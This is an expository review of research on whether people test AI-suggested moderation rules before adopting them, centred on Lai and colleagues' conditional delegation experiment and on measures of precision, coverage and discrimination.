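# How people assess machine-suggested rules before adopting them

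## What a machine-suggested rule is and what testing one requires

A machine-suggested rule is a general if-then statement that an AI system proposes, or that its explanation suggests, and that a person may apply to many cases. For example, a moderator wants fewer insults in her online forum, and an AI system offers her the rule "if a comment contains the word 'idiot', remove it." She adopts the rule when she decides to put it into use. Once she saves it, software applies it to every new comment without asking her again.

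A forum moderator who is offered a rule about comments containing "idiot" can adopt or reject it at once. She can also make a plausibility judgement, which means deciding whether the rule sounds right from what she already believes about her members and how they talk, without looking at cases. Or she can test the rule by searching the forum for comments that contain "idiot", reading some of them, and counting how many she would have removed herself.

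Few experiments have directly examined which of these things people do. Much of the evidence comes from related situations in which people accept or overrule single AI answers, write their own rules, or test hypotheses in general. This evidence applies only partly to the moderator's case.

### Where the rules come from

In moderation tools, a rule usually labels a text directly when a statement about that text is true. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, built a tool in which users combine such statements. One of their example rules removes a comment only if it contains an attack, mentions politics and is not about gun rights.

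Large forums already rely heavily on rules of this kind. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites Reddit's figures for AutoModerator, the site's rule-based moderation tool, which removed about 103.6 million pieces of content in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that moderators removed. Moderators write AutoModerator's rules themselves, but machines can now supply part or all of a rule. In Wang and colleagues' tool, a large language model suggests phrases similar to those the user has typed, and each phrase she accepts widens the rule. Other systems have a language model write the whole rule by summarising what violating posts have in common. *CHAIRO* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, criticises this approach because the model relies on general knowledge and often neglects a platform's own guidelines. A rule written this way may therefore fail on a moderator's own forum even if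 it suits forums in general.

Suggested rules also appear outside moderation. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes an algorithm that turns records of people working with an AI system into plain-language rules about when to rely on the system, ignore it or work through the task with it. People learn these rules before they start work.

A person can also use a rule to decide when to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, which reports an experiment on comment moderation, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) use the term conditional delegation for setting rules in advance about when the model's decisions will count. The moderator's rule would then be to report a comment if it contains "idiot" and the model predicts that it is toxic.

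### Precision and coverage

Two numbers describe how good a rule is. Precision is the share of cases it gets right, of those it acts on. Coverage is how many cases it acts on. For a conditional delegation rule with keyword *r*, precision is

$$\text{precision}(r) = \frac{\text{toxic comments that contain } r \text{ and that the model predicts toxic}}{\text{all comments that contain } r \text{ and that the model predicts toxic}}$$

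For a plain removal rule, the condition about the model drops out of both lines.

A moderator cannot tell a rule's coverage or precision from the keyword alone, and the two kinds of rule can differ widely on both. Suppose "idiot" occurs in 1,000 comments, of which 600 are toxic. The plain rule removes all 1,000, so its coverage is 1,000 and its precision is 60%. If the model predicts that 500 of these comments are toxic and is right about 450, the delegation rule has a coverage of 500 and a precision of 90%. It removes 50 non-toxic comments instead of 400, but it leaves up 150 toxic ones.

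People may also weigh the two numbers badly even when they have both. Research on rule learning uses a related pair, confidence, which corresponds to precision, and support, which measures how much of the data bears the rule out. *Editable Machine Learning Models?*, a paper on software for studying how people handle rules, describes an earlier experiment by the same group in which users almost ignored support when they saw it next to confidence. The paper links this to people's known insensitivity to sample size. Participants in that experiment judged rules on a questionnaire and didn't have to put any into use. If people weigh the numbers the same way when deciding whether to use a rule, one that was right on three comments out of three will look better to them than one that was right on 370 out of 400.

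A rule's precision also depends on the cases it is applied to. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on explaining predictions with rules, defines precision as an expected value over a stated distribution of cases. The same word can be an insult on a politics forum and a term of affection on a forum for old friends. In conditional delegation, the model also usually performs worse on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ from its training data. A rule's good record on one site is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

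### How an explanation becomes a suggestion

An AI system can suggest a rule through its explanations, even if it never explicitly proposes one. Many systems come with explanations, which take two main forms. A local explanation describes why the model made one particular prediction. For example, the interface might highlight "idiot" in a comment because that word led the model to classify the comment as toxic. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. Lai and colleagues made theirs by counting which words the model most often based its predictions on and listing the top fifteen.

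Such a list of fifteen keywords describes the model, but a moderator adding rules can also enter them as rules. Lai and colleagues hypothesised that the keywords would suggest rules to consider and perhaps help people judge a given rule.

The list ranks words by how often the model uses them, not by how often the model is right when it does. "You" came first on both of the lists that Lai and colleagues produced, one for Wikipedia comments and one for Reddit. The Reddit list also included "she", "guy" and "her", with "idiot" fifteenth. As a plain removal rule, "you" would delete a large part of any conversation, but as a delegation rule it could work well if the model can tell an attack from ordinary address. The moderator needs to look at comments to check whether it can.

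Some explanations are already rules. Anchors, the method that grew out of *Nothing Else Matters*, explains a prediction by finding conditions under which the model would nearly always predict the same thing. According to *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version, the algorithm picks the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably meet a chosen precision threshold. Precision here measures agreement with the model's own prediction, so a rule can score 95% even if the model makes the same mistake in 95 of every 100 cases the rule covers. A person who wants to know whether the rule holds in the world still has to check it against real-world data.

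### One answer and a thousand comments

Most research on reliance on AI concerns single answers. A person sees a question and an AI system's answer, then accepts or overrules it. Overreliance here means accepting a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), for example, people answered questions in teams with AI systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both available AI responses. Deferring mostly helped, since the teams got 81.7% of answers right, while the humans alone got only slightly more than a third right. When someone dropped a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, the team lost only that question.

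A bad rule keeps making errors for as long as it is in force. If the moderator adopts the plain "idiot" rule, which has 60% precision, it will remove 400 innocent comments out of every 1,000 it acts on. She also has to decide before most of those comments exist, whereas a person who accepts a single answer can at least see the question.

She may not find out afterwards either. Song and colleagues interviewed five Reddit moderators, who said wrongful removals are hard to spot once a rule is running. The moderators learn of them when a user appeals or when they check the log of removed posts, which one admitted to doing rarely. Some users leave instead of appealing, which *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) names as a risk of removing posts by keyword.

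The precision a rule needs depends on how much harm a wrongful removal does compared with the good a correct one does. If the harm is *c* times the good, a rule with precision *p* does more good than harm when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If the harm and good are equal, precision must be above 50%, and even the plain "idiot" rule is worth having. If the harm is three times the good, precision must be above 75%, so the plain rule is no longer precise enough, but the delegation rule, at 90%, still is.

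### What a test involves

To test the rule, the moderator needs a random sample of the comments it covers and her own verdict on each. Random selection matters because search results often put the newest comments first, and one heated thread can fill the page. She needs her own verdict because the model's label is part of what she is testing. Because she reads only comments that match the rule, she is running what psychologists call positive tests. These can reveal wrongful removals but not the insults that the rule misses.

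Software can do the counting if somebody has already labelled the cases. The rule editor in *Editable Machine Learning Models?* lets a user score a list of rules on a chosen data set; in one example, ten rules classified 19 of 20 animals correctly. Moderators often have no labelled comments, as Lai and colleagues point out, so they have to read the comments themselves. Some tools do not make even that easy. The moderators Song and colleagues interviewed had no way to estimate a rule's effect in advance, and two of them posted test messages from fake accounts to see what AutoModerator would do, though a few invented posts are a poor substitute for what members write. These moderators were checking rules they had written themselves, but someone testing a suggested rule with the same tool would face the same obstacle.

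How often a bad rule passes her test depends partly on how many comments she reads. Suppose she takes 10 matching comments at random and adopts the rule if at least 9 are right. If the rule's true precision is 90%, the chance that all 10 are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that exactly 9 are right is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 39%, so the rule passes about 74% of the time. A rule with 60% precision passes about 5% of the time. If she reads only 3 comments and requires all of them to be right, the rule with 90% precision passes about 73% of the time (0.9³) and the rule with 60% precision about 22% (0.6³).

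The table also includes a longer test. Its last column shows what share of the rules she adopts would have 90% precision if half of the suggested rules had 90% precision and half had 60%. The times are based on ten seconds per comment.

| Comments read | Must be right | 90% rule passes | 60% rule passes | Time | Better rules among those adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 100% | none | 50% |
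| 3 | 3 | 73% | 22% | 30 seconds | 77% |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 5% | 1 min 40 s | 94% |
| 30 | 24 | 97% | 2% | 5 minutes | 98% |

Whether she reads 3 comments or 10, the test rejects the good 90% rule about a quarter of the time. Reading the extra seven makes her less likely to accept the bad 60% rule. If she lowered the bar to 8 out of 10, the 90% rule would pass 93% of the time, but the 60% rule would pass 17% of the time instead of 5%. She can improve both rates at once only by reading more comments.

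This is a simple trade-off between speed and accuracy, and each further comment tends to improve accuracy less than the one before. The work also grows with the number of suggestions. Reading thirty comments for each word on a fifteen-word list means reading 450 comments, which takes an hour and a quarter. Learning a rule's precision to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 185 comments according to Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious general bound. *Nothing Else Matters* uses bounds of this type to decide between candidate rules. A computer that can query the model at will can easily sample that many cases, but a volunteer has limited time.

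Judging a rule by its plausibility avoids all this reading and is sometimes the sensible choice. For example, one rule in a test of the editor in *Editable Machine Learning Models?* classes an animal as a mammal if it gives milk and is the size of a cat. People can accept that rule without looking at cases. A test also adds less when the person has good background knowledge. If the moderator knows her forum well enough that 90% of the rules she finds plausible are of the better kind, a three-comment test raises that share only to about 97%.

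A rule can be easy to agree with and still perform badly. In *Editable XAI* (2026), participants had to write a rule that they could understand and agree with while also trying to raise its accuracy, but these two aims may favor different rules. For example, "Remove comments that say 'idiot'" is easy to agree with, but whether its precision is 90% or 60% depends on how a forum's members use the word, which the person assessing the rule may not know.

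There are three views of how people make this choice. One is that people adopt the rule an interface suggests because the suggestion itself brings the rule to mind and makes it seem worth using. Another is that people skip checks that are not worth the effort, and would read more comments if errors had worse consequences for them or reading took less effort. The third is that people check suggested rules against their own knowledge rather than against cases.

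## The content moderation experiment that raised the question

An experiment by Lai and colleagues raised, almost by accident, the question of whether people test machine-suggested rules. The experiment, presented in 2022 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, tested whether people could get better results from an imperfect model by choosing which comments to trust it on. Some participants saw the model's predictions and a list of the words it used most. They wrote rules faster than people who saw only the predictions, but on one of the two data sets their rules, taken together, performed worse. The researchers suspected that people had taken words from the list without checking them properly.

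Participants in this experiment chose rules to put into use, so it offers direct evidence about adoption. The researchers built their model on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Current models are far more capable, so the precision figures below don't show what a moderator would get today. The way people treat a list of suggested words may have changed less.

### How conditional delegation works

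AI advice on single cases suits a judge deciding on bail, but nobody can review every comment on a busy site. For such high-volume work, Lai and colleagues proposed conditional delegation, in which a person looks at how the model behaves on different kinds of cases and then writes rules for which cases it should handle. Cases outside the rules can go to a human reviewer or another model. In the experiment, as in Reddit's current rule-based moderation, comments that matched no rule got no action.

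The researchers had already run a version of their model without such limits on a Reddit forum. It reported so many harmless comments that the moderators asked them to shut it down.

The experiment covers only moderation, but they also describe other uses. A judge could specify in advance when she wants to see an estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and a doctor could choose which groups of patients she relies on AI alerts for.

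### What participants did

The model had two parts. One part picked out a few words from a comment, and the other used only those words to predict whether the comment was toxic. The interface therefore highlighted the words the model had used to make its prediction, which not every explanation method does.

The researchers trained the model on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants then worked with about 23,000 other Wikipedia comments, and half with about 22,000 Reddit comments, which served as out-of-distribution data. On its own, the model had a precision of 89% on Wikipedia and 54% on Reddit. Raising the threshold hardly helped on Reddit, where precision was 58% even when the model reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic. Participants did not see any of these figures.

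The 240 participants were crowdworkers in the United States who did the task for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers later excluded six who got at least half of four practice judgements wrong. Of the remaining 234, 181 said they had little or no knowledge of AI, and 149 said the same about content moderation. On each site, about 30 people worked under each of four conditions:

- The no-model group searched for comments and read them without any help from the model. Their rules reported every comment that contained the keyword.
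- The labels group also saw whether the model predicted each comment to be toxic. Their rules, like those of the two groups below, reported a comment only if it contained the keyword and the model predicted that it was toxic.
- The highlights group saw the labels and, in comments that the model predicted to be toxic, the words behind the prediction. This is a local explanation.
- The word-list group saw the labels, the highlights and a list of the 15 words that the model used most on that site. The list is a global explanation.

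Participants typed a keyword into a search box to see the comments that contained it. Those in the word-list group could also search for a word by clicking it on the list. Participants could load random comments and, if they had the model's labels, show only the comments with one label. When they were satisfied with a keyword, they pressed a button to add it as a rule. Everyone had to write at least ten rules and could stop any time after that. They earned a small bonus that grew with each toxic comment their rules reported and shrank with each harmless one.

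The interface showed how many comments each rule matched (its coverage), but participants had to read comments to learn anything about how often the model was right about them (its precision). The instructions told them to look for keywords that were common, that the model handled accurately and that caught different kinds of toxic comment.

### Average precision and union precision

Lai and colleagues scored each participant's rules in two ways. Average precision is the mean of the precision of the single rules. If *R* is the participant's set of keywords and |*R*| is the number of keywords in it, then

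$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \text{precision}(r)$$

Union precision treats the whole set as one large rule:

$$\text{union precision} = \frac{\text{toxic comments that contain any word in } R \text{ and that the model predicts toxic}}{\text{all comments that contain any word in } R \text{ and that the model predicts toxic}}$$

For the no-model group, the condition about the model drops out of both formulas.

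The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a moderator delegates comments with "idiot", where the model reports 500 comments, 450 of them correctly, and comments with "hell", where it reports 4,500, 2,250 of them correctly. The first rule has a precision of 90% and the second 50%, so her average precision is 70%. If no comment contains both words, the two rules together report 5,000 comments, 2,700 of them correctly, so her union precision is only 54%. If "hell" were rare on her forum, and the model reported only 50 comments with it, 25 of them correctly, her average precision would still be 70%, but her union precision would be 475 out of 550, or 86%.

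Average precision weights every rule equally, while union precision weights each rule in proportion to the number of comments it reports. Union precision reflects what forum members experience, because it describes the comments that are actually removed.

### The results

The table shows the mean for each group. The last five rows combine the two sites because the researchers found no significant difference between them in speed or activity.

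| Measure | No model | Labels | Highlights | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, Wikipedia | 78.8% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| Union precision, Wikipedia | 78.7% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Average precision, Reddit | 62.8% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 61.9% |
| Union precision, Reddit | 69.4% | 67.6% | 64.2% | 59.4% |
| Rules per minute | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Minutes spent | 9.7 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 9.6 |
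| Rules written | 10.6 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Logged actions | 38.3 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 51.6 |
| Overlap with the 15 words | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Conditional delegation worked on both sites, as people who wrote rules for the model achieved higher precision than the model did alone. On Wikipedia they also did far better than the no-model group, whose rules were less precise than the unaided model. On Reddit the model was too weak to give them this advantage, and the no-model group had the highest union precision.

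The word-list group wrote rules faster than the labels group (p = 0.031, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the conditions had no effect). The word-list group was no faster than people who worked without a model. Checking the model's labels seems to have slowed people down, and the explanations offset the delay. The word-list group's rules also overlapped more with the model's 15 words.

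On Reddit, the group with the word list had lower union precision than the group with the model's labels (p = 0.028) and the group with no model (p = 0.004). Average precision on Reddit did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.864). On Wikipedia, people with the word list did as well as those with the model's labels.

The quality of the two lists helps explain why the loss appeared on only one site. On Wikipedia, most of the 15 words had higher precision as delegation rules than the model had alone, so a person could do well by copying words from the list almost blindly. On Reddit, only six did. Two of these were "she" and "her", which few people would think of as signs of abuse. The other four were insults, but "idiot", which was also on the Reddit list, was not among them.

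The list ranks words by frequency, which favours common words and also helps explain how union precision could fall while average precision hardly moved. For example, suppose a participant has 12 rules with an average precision of 62.6%, which together report 2,000 Reddit comments with a union precision of 68%. She then adds one very common word that reports another 2,000 comments and is right about half of them. Her average precision drops by one percentage point, to 61.6%, but her union precision drops by nine, to 59%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to the real difference between the labels group and the word-list group, so a single bad choice per person could have produced that difference.

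### What the researchers inferred and what they measured

Lai and colleagues attribute the loss to priming, which means that seeing a word makes a person more likely to think of it and use it. They first write that participants "may have" chosen words from the list "without carefully examining the model behaviors with them", but in the next paragraph they state without qualification that keyword explanations have a priming effect. They also suggest that highlights prime people less because they are scattered over many comments, and they call for designs that make people check keywords more carefully.

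This explanation claims that the list influenced which words people considered and that people then failed to check them. The overlap figures support the first claim. If they give the share of a participant's rules that were on the list, the word-list group adopted about four listed words each and the labels group about three. The paper reports no statistical test of this difference. The labels group came up with its three words without seeing the list, because several of the 15 are swear words and insults that anyone might think of.

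The evidence that people failed to check is much weaker. The software logged 13 types of action, including searches and requests for more comments, but the paper reports only the total for each group. It does not report how many comments participants looked at before adopting a particular word, or whether they looked at fewer when the word came from the list.

The word-list group logged 51.6 actions on average, significantly more than the 38.3 in the no-model group, so the totals do not suggest that it was idle. Part of the difference may come from buttons that the no-model group did not have, such as the filter for predicted labels. People with the word list took slightly fewer actions than the labels group and wrote slightly more rules, averaging about 4.2 actions per rule instead of 4.8. That difference is small, and an action might be anything from a careful search to a stray click.

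Time spent per rule is a better indication of how much participants tested their rules. Dividing the minutes spent by the number of rules gives about 47 seconds per rule with the word list, 66 seconds with labels alone and 55 seconds without a model. At ten seconds per comment, participants could have read four or five comments per rule with the word list and six or seven with labels alone, if they had done nothing else. But they also had to think of words, search for them and reject some, so people in every group probably tested their rules lightly or not at all. Those with the word list may have tested them a little less, but the differences in total time were not statistically significant.

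### The example that does not fit

The researchers give the swear word "fuck", second on the list, as an example of a listed word that may have misled people on Reddit, where users often write it without insulting anyone. But 58.6% of the word-list group adopted it on Reddit, the same share as in the labels group, which had no list. The word therefore cannot explain why people with the list did worse than people with labels alone. It may help explain the gap with the no-model group, where it was not among the ten most popular rules and at most 30% of people chose it.

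People who saw the Reddit list were less likely than the labels group to adopt another popular word, a vulgar insult in third place on the list (65.5% compared with 86.2%). The word was both common and precise, and as a delegation rule it scored higher than any other word that participants chose for Reddit. If the list simply made people adopt what they saw, more of the people who saw it should have adopted the word. With 29 people in each group, the difference is six people and may be chance.

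The list may have led people to words that the paper doesn't mention, since it reports only the ten most popular rules in each group. "Idiot" is in the top ten for the word-list group on Reddit, at 34.5%, and for no other group. This could be priming, but the tenth most popular word in the labels group had 31.0%, so "idiot" could have missed that group's top ten by just one person. "You" topped the list and occurs in many comments, so a few participants who adopted it could have lowered their group's union precision considerably. The paper does not report how many did.

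### Other ways to get the same result

A list can lower precision even if everyone who sees it is as careful as before. Suppose each person reads three comments for every candidate word and adopts the word if the rule is right about all three. In the earlier calculation for this test, half of the candidates had 90% precision and half had 60%, and 77% of the adopted rules had 90% precision. If a list changes the mix so that only six in fifteen candidates have 90% precision, that share falls to 69%.

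Participants may also have checked a word and disagreed with the data set's labels. The Reddit comments came from a collection of hate speech. If its labels mark hatred of particular groups but not ordinary rudeness, a participant could read ten comments that call another user an idiot, judge them all toxic by her own standard and adopt the rule, but the scoring would count most of them as mistakes. The precision figures fit this possibility, since slurs against groups were among the most precise words on Reddit, while general swear words had low precision.

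The survey afterwards does not show whether people in the word-list group checked their rules. On Reddit, people rated their confidence that their rules improved the model at 3.8 out of 5 in the labels group, 3.6 in the highlights group and 3.7 in the word-list group, and the differences were not significant. People with the list evidently did not notice that their rules were worse. They may not have checked them, or they may have checked too few comments or judged the comments by a different standard.

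### How firm the loss itself is

The design makes it hard to blame the word list in particular, because people in the word-list group also saw highlights. Comparing them with the labels group measures the combined effect of both explanations, while comparing them with the highlights group isolates the effect of the list. The highlights group's union precision on Reddit was 64.2%, about halfway between the other two, and Lai and colleagues report no significant difference between it and either of them. The speed gain is also hard to attribute to the list, since people with highlights alone already wrote 1.4 rules per minute.

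The comparison with the no-model group involves even more differences. Participants in that group wrote rules that reported every comment with the keyword, while the other groups' rules reported only the matching comments that the model predicted to be toxic. So two people in different groups could choose the same words and get different scores.

The statistical evidence is moderate. The researchers planned the experiment's size using a significance threshold of 0.01. The comparison with the no-model group meets that threshold, but the comparison with the labels group (p = 0.028) and the gain in speed do not. The researchers also scored participants on toxic comments reported minus harmless ones reported, which is close to what the bonus paid for. On Reddit, the labels group scored higher than the word-list group, 1,514 to 984, but the difference was not significant. The researchers call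 this score highly volatile because two insults account for so much of it.

The contrast between the sites also does not isolate the effect of out-of-distribution data. The model was less accurate on Reddit, but the comments also differed in kind, and participants may have been more used to how people write there. The researchers acknowledge this. The result could mean that a word list does harm when data differ from the training data, or simply when the model is poor.

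Real moderators might behave differently because they know their forum's language, have records of earlier decisions and live with the rules they adopt. The crowdworkers spent about ten minutes on the task, and most stopped soon after the required ten rules. The researchers expected experts to do better but did not test any. A moderator who already knows how her members use "idiot" needs the list less and is harder to mislead with it. But she may also be sure enough of her knowledge to skip the search.

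### Later work

The Reddit comparison between the word list and labels alone involved 58 people, and nobody appears to have repeated it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, describes the result as a negative effect of global explanations on union precision, although the loss appeared only on Reddit. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, mentions conditional delegation as one way of dividing work. Other papers cite the experiment but study different questions, such as bias in the moderation of online conflicts (*Power Echoes*, 2026) and trust in AI agents as everyday assistants (*Plan-Then-Execute*, 2025).

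Moderation tools have moved beyond keywords. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool in which a user explains in ordinary language which comments to catch and labels a few examples. When the filter makes mistakes, a language model proposes changes to its instructions and the user chooses among them. All 16 participants in a laboratory experiment preferred this method to a fully automatic one, and the two performed about equally well. The experiment compared ways of revising a filter, so it cannot show whether people check a rule less carefully because a machine suggested it.

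The form of a suggestion may affect how closely people look at it. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), eight people saw the words that a model used to detect fake reviews. All eight found the words confusing on their own, and some made up explanations unrelated to how the model worked. When a language model suggested a general pattern behind the words, participants compared it with their own reasoning, and seven of the eight accepted some patterns but not others. The study was very small, looked at how people interpret single predictions, and didn't require anyone to adopt a rule. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people would treat a written-out suggestion from a modern model exactly as they treated a bare list of 15 words.

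*Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the moderator's situation. The researchers asked 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India to draft group rules with Meta AI, the chatbot built into the app. The administrators then looked at mock-ups in which the chatbot flagged messages and proposed rules that they could accept, edit or delete. They welcomed rules they had overlooked, picked the ones that suited their group and changed the tone of others. These were rules for members to follow, not conditions for software to apply, and the researchers did not measure how well any of them worked. The administrators shared no messages from their groups during the sessions, so the chatbot had no real cases they could use to test its proposals.

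## How experiments measure whether a rule was tested

An experiment can show whether people test suggested rules only if it records something that testing would change. Researchers can record what people do before they adopt a rule, how closely their rules match the suggested ones, how well their rules perform, and whether they adopt good suggestions more often than bad ones. Lai and colleagues' moderation experiment used the first three measures. The fourth comes from research on single AI answers and needs some adapting to fit rules.

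### Traces of behaviour

The most direct evidence that a moderator tested the "idiot" rule would be a record showing that she opened comments containing that word before adopting it. Lai and colleagues collected part of such a record but published only totals. They treated the number of actions as a better sign of engagement than the number of rules, because a participant can search for a word and then not add it. Searches that didn't lead to a rule would be worth reporting separately. A participant who searches for 20 words and adopts 12 has turned down eight, perhaps because of comments she read, while one who adopts all 12 words she searches for may have read nothing.

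A search does not prove that anyone read the results. Clicking a word on Lai and colleagues' list automatically ran a search for it, so the log could contain a search before adoption even if the participant looked only at the word. Software that reveals comments one at a time would give clearer evidence of reading. Time per rule is a cruder measure, since a participant can spend a minute reading comments, thinking of the next word or answering the phone.

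Attention checks mostly catch people who are not reading the instructions, so a participant can pass them and still adopt every rule without testing it. Lai and colleagues asked three attention-check questions, one of them about the bonus. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments on AI advice about food, which excluded 28 of 313 participants for their answers to questions such as what colour the sky is.

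Few researchers collect better records of whether people tested a rule. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. They found that researchers add features meant to make people think harder about the advice but barely measure how people engage with those features.

### Overlap with the suggestions

If a moderator adopts a rule containing the word "idiot" after an AI system suggests it, she might have thought of the word anyway. *Adaptive Rule Discovery for Labeling Text Data* (2020), which describes a tool that proposes labelling rules to experts, notes that people who write rules independently are likely to write identical or similar ones. A count of how many adopted rules match the suggestions therefore needs a control group that saw no suggestions.

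Lai and colleagues' results show how much difference the control makes. In the no-model group, 73.3% of people chose the vulgar insult that ranked third on the Reddit list, compared with 65.5% of those who saw the list, so the word's high adoption rate is not evidence that the list influenced them. On average, people with no model matched the 15 words about two thirds as much as people with the list did, so most of the overlap would probably have occurred without any suggestion.

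*Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI judgements, uses a control group to estimate how often people accepted single pieces of advice when nobody had recorded it directly. The estimate divides the change that the advice produced by the largest change it could have produced. For a rule that a share $p_0$ of people adopt unaided and a share $p_1$ adopt when it is suggested, this gives

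$$\text{estimated acceptance} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

If 40% of moderators would write the "idiot" rule unaided and 55% adopt it when an AI system suggests it, the estimated acceptance rate is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The raw adoption rate of 55% makes the suggestion look more than twice as influential. For the insult on Reddit, the formula gives a negative number, which can't be an acceptance rate.

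A control group can also show whether suggestions lead people to contribute fewer ideas of their own. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), expert annotators labelled phrases in texts. Those who started from a model's suggestions found slightly more of the correct labels overall than those who started without any, but they added fewer labels of their own. A moderator with a list might likewise stop looking for words that aren't on it.

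Even with a control group, the overlap between a moderator's rule and the machine's suggested words doesn't show whether the moderator tested those words. A moderator who reads thirty comments for each suggested word and keeps only the good words may end up with as many of them as one who copies the list without checking it.

### Precision, coverage and speed

Precision and coverage are weak evidence of testing, since they also depend on the quality of the suggestions. Suppose again that good rules have 90% precision and bad ones 60%. A moderator who copies a whole list with 12 good words out of 15 gets an average precision of 84%. Another moderator has a list with only six good words out of 15. She tests each word by reading three comments and adopts it if all three are right. Her average precision is about 81%, which is lower than the first moderator's even though he did no testing.

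People can also achieve high coverage without testing rules when the interface displays the number of matching comments, as Lai and colleagues' did. Rules per minute is ambiguous too, because it rises both when people skip the reading and when a list saves them from having to think of words. An experiment can distinguish these causes by timing the search for a candidate separately from the decision about it.

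### Telling good suggestions from bad ones

Someone who tests rules should adopt more of the good ones than of the bad ones. The difference is a measure of discrimination:

$$\text{discrimination} = \text{share of good suggestions adopted} - \text{share of bad suggestions adopted}$$

The first share is called the hit rate and the second the false-alarm rate. A score of 0 means the person adopts good and bad rules equally often, and a score of 1 means she adopts every good rule and no bad ones.

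Suppose two groups of moderators each see 20 suggested rules, ten with 90% precision and ten with 60%. Every rule removes 100 comments, and no comment matches two rules.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good rules adopted | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Bad rules adopted | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adoption rate | 50% | 50% |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average precision | 75% | 87% |
| Harmless comments removed, out of 1,000 | 250 | 130 |

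Adoption rate alone doesn't distinguish the groups, because both rejected half of the suggestions. Since half of the suggestions were bad, a researcher might even conclude that both groups were suitably cautious, although Group A could have made its choices by tossing a coin. If a wrongful removal does three times as much harm as a correct removal does good, the harm from Group A's 250 wrongful removals cancels the benefit of its 750 correct ones, and the forum would be no worse off with no rules at all. On the same assumption, Group B's rules have a net benefit equal to that of 480 correct removals.

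Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure this kind of loss for single answers. They compare people's results with the best a person could do by always or never following the AI, and with the best she could do by choosing perfectly, case by case, with the information available. They divide any shortfall from the second benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

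In the example, adopting all 20 rules or none of them gives a net benefit of 0, and adopting only the ten good ones gives 600. Groups A and B both adopted the right number of rules, so neither has any reliance loss. Through poor discrimination, Group A lost all of the possible gain and Group B lost a fifth of it. A third group that adopted all ten good rules and six bad ones would have a net benefit of 240, the most anyone could get by adopting 16 of these rules. Its whole loss would come from adopting too many, although its discrimination score would be only 0.4.

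The third group shows that the simple difference mixes two things: how well people can tell the rules apart, and how much evidence they demand before adopting one. Signal detection theory separates them. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

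where *d′* measures the ability to tell good from bad and *c* the strictness of the threshold. Consider a moderator who reads ten comments per rule. If she requires nine to be right, she adopts 74% of the good rules and 5% of the bad ones. If she requires eight, she adopts 93% and 17%. Her *d′* hardly changes (2.3 and 2.4) because she reads the same number of comments, but *c* falls from 0.5 to −0.3. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss such a shift in threshold.

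With planted rules, researchers can compare a discrimination score with the score that a given amount of reading would produce. For the rules in the example, reading three comments and requiring all three to be right gives 0.51. Reading ten and requiring nine gives 0.69, and reading thirty and requiring 24 gives 0.96. But a moderator who knows how her members talk could reach 0.5 without opening a comment, and one who reads carefully but has a different idea of what counts as toxic could score close to 0. Discrimination measures how well people choose, so researchers still need traces of behaviour to find out whether people chose by testing.

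Group averages can hide large differences between people. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions*, most annotators accepted between 10% and 20% of the incorrect suggestions, but one accepted 8% and another 58%.

### What people say about a rule

Researchers could ask people why they adopted a rule or how well they understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such statements with what people could do. Its 200 participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions but did not adopt rules, so this evidence bears only indirectly on rule testing.

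Participants saw jagged curves that the AI had sorted into two classes by whether one particular stretch of each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed coloured highlighting to show them which stretch mattered. They still had to work out what to look for there. The researchers divided participants into four groups and shifted the highlighting so that it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

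The groups with 100%, 85%, 70% and 55% overlap averaged 69%, 63%, 54% and 53% correct answers, respectively. Guessing would have produced 50%. The difference in scores between the groups with 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, but the groups with 70% and 55% overlap did clearly worse than the group with fully correct highlighting.

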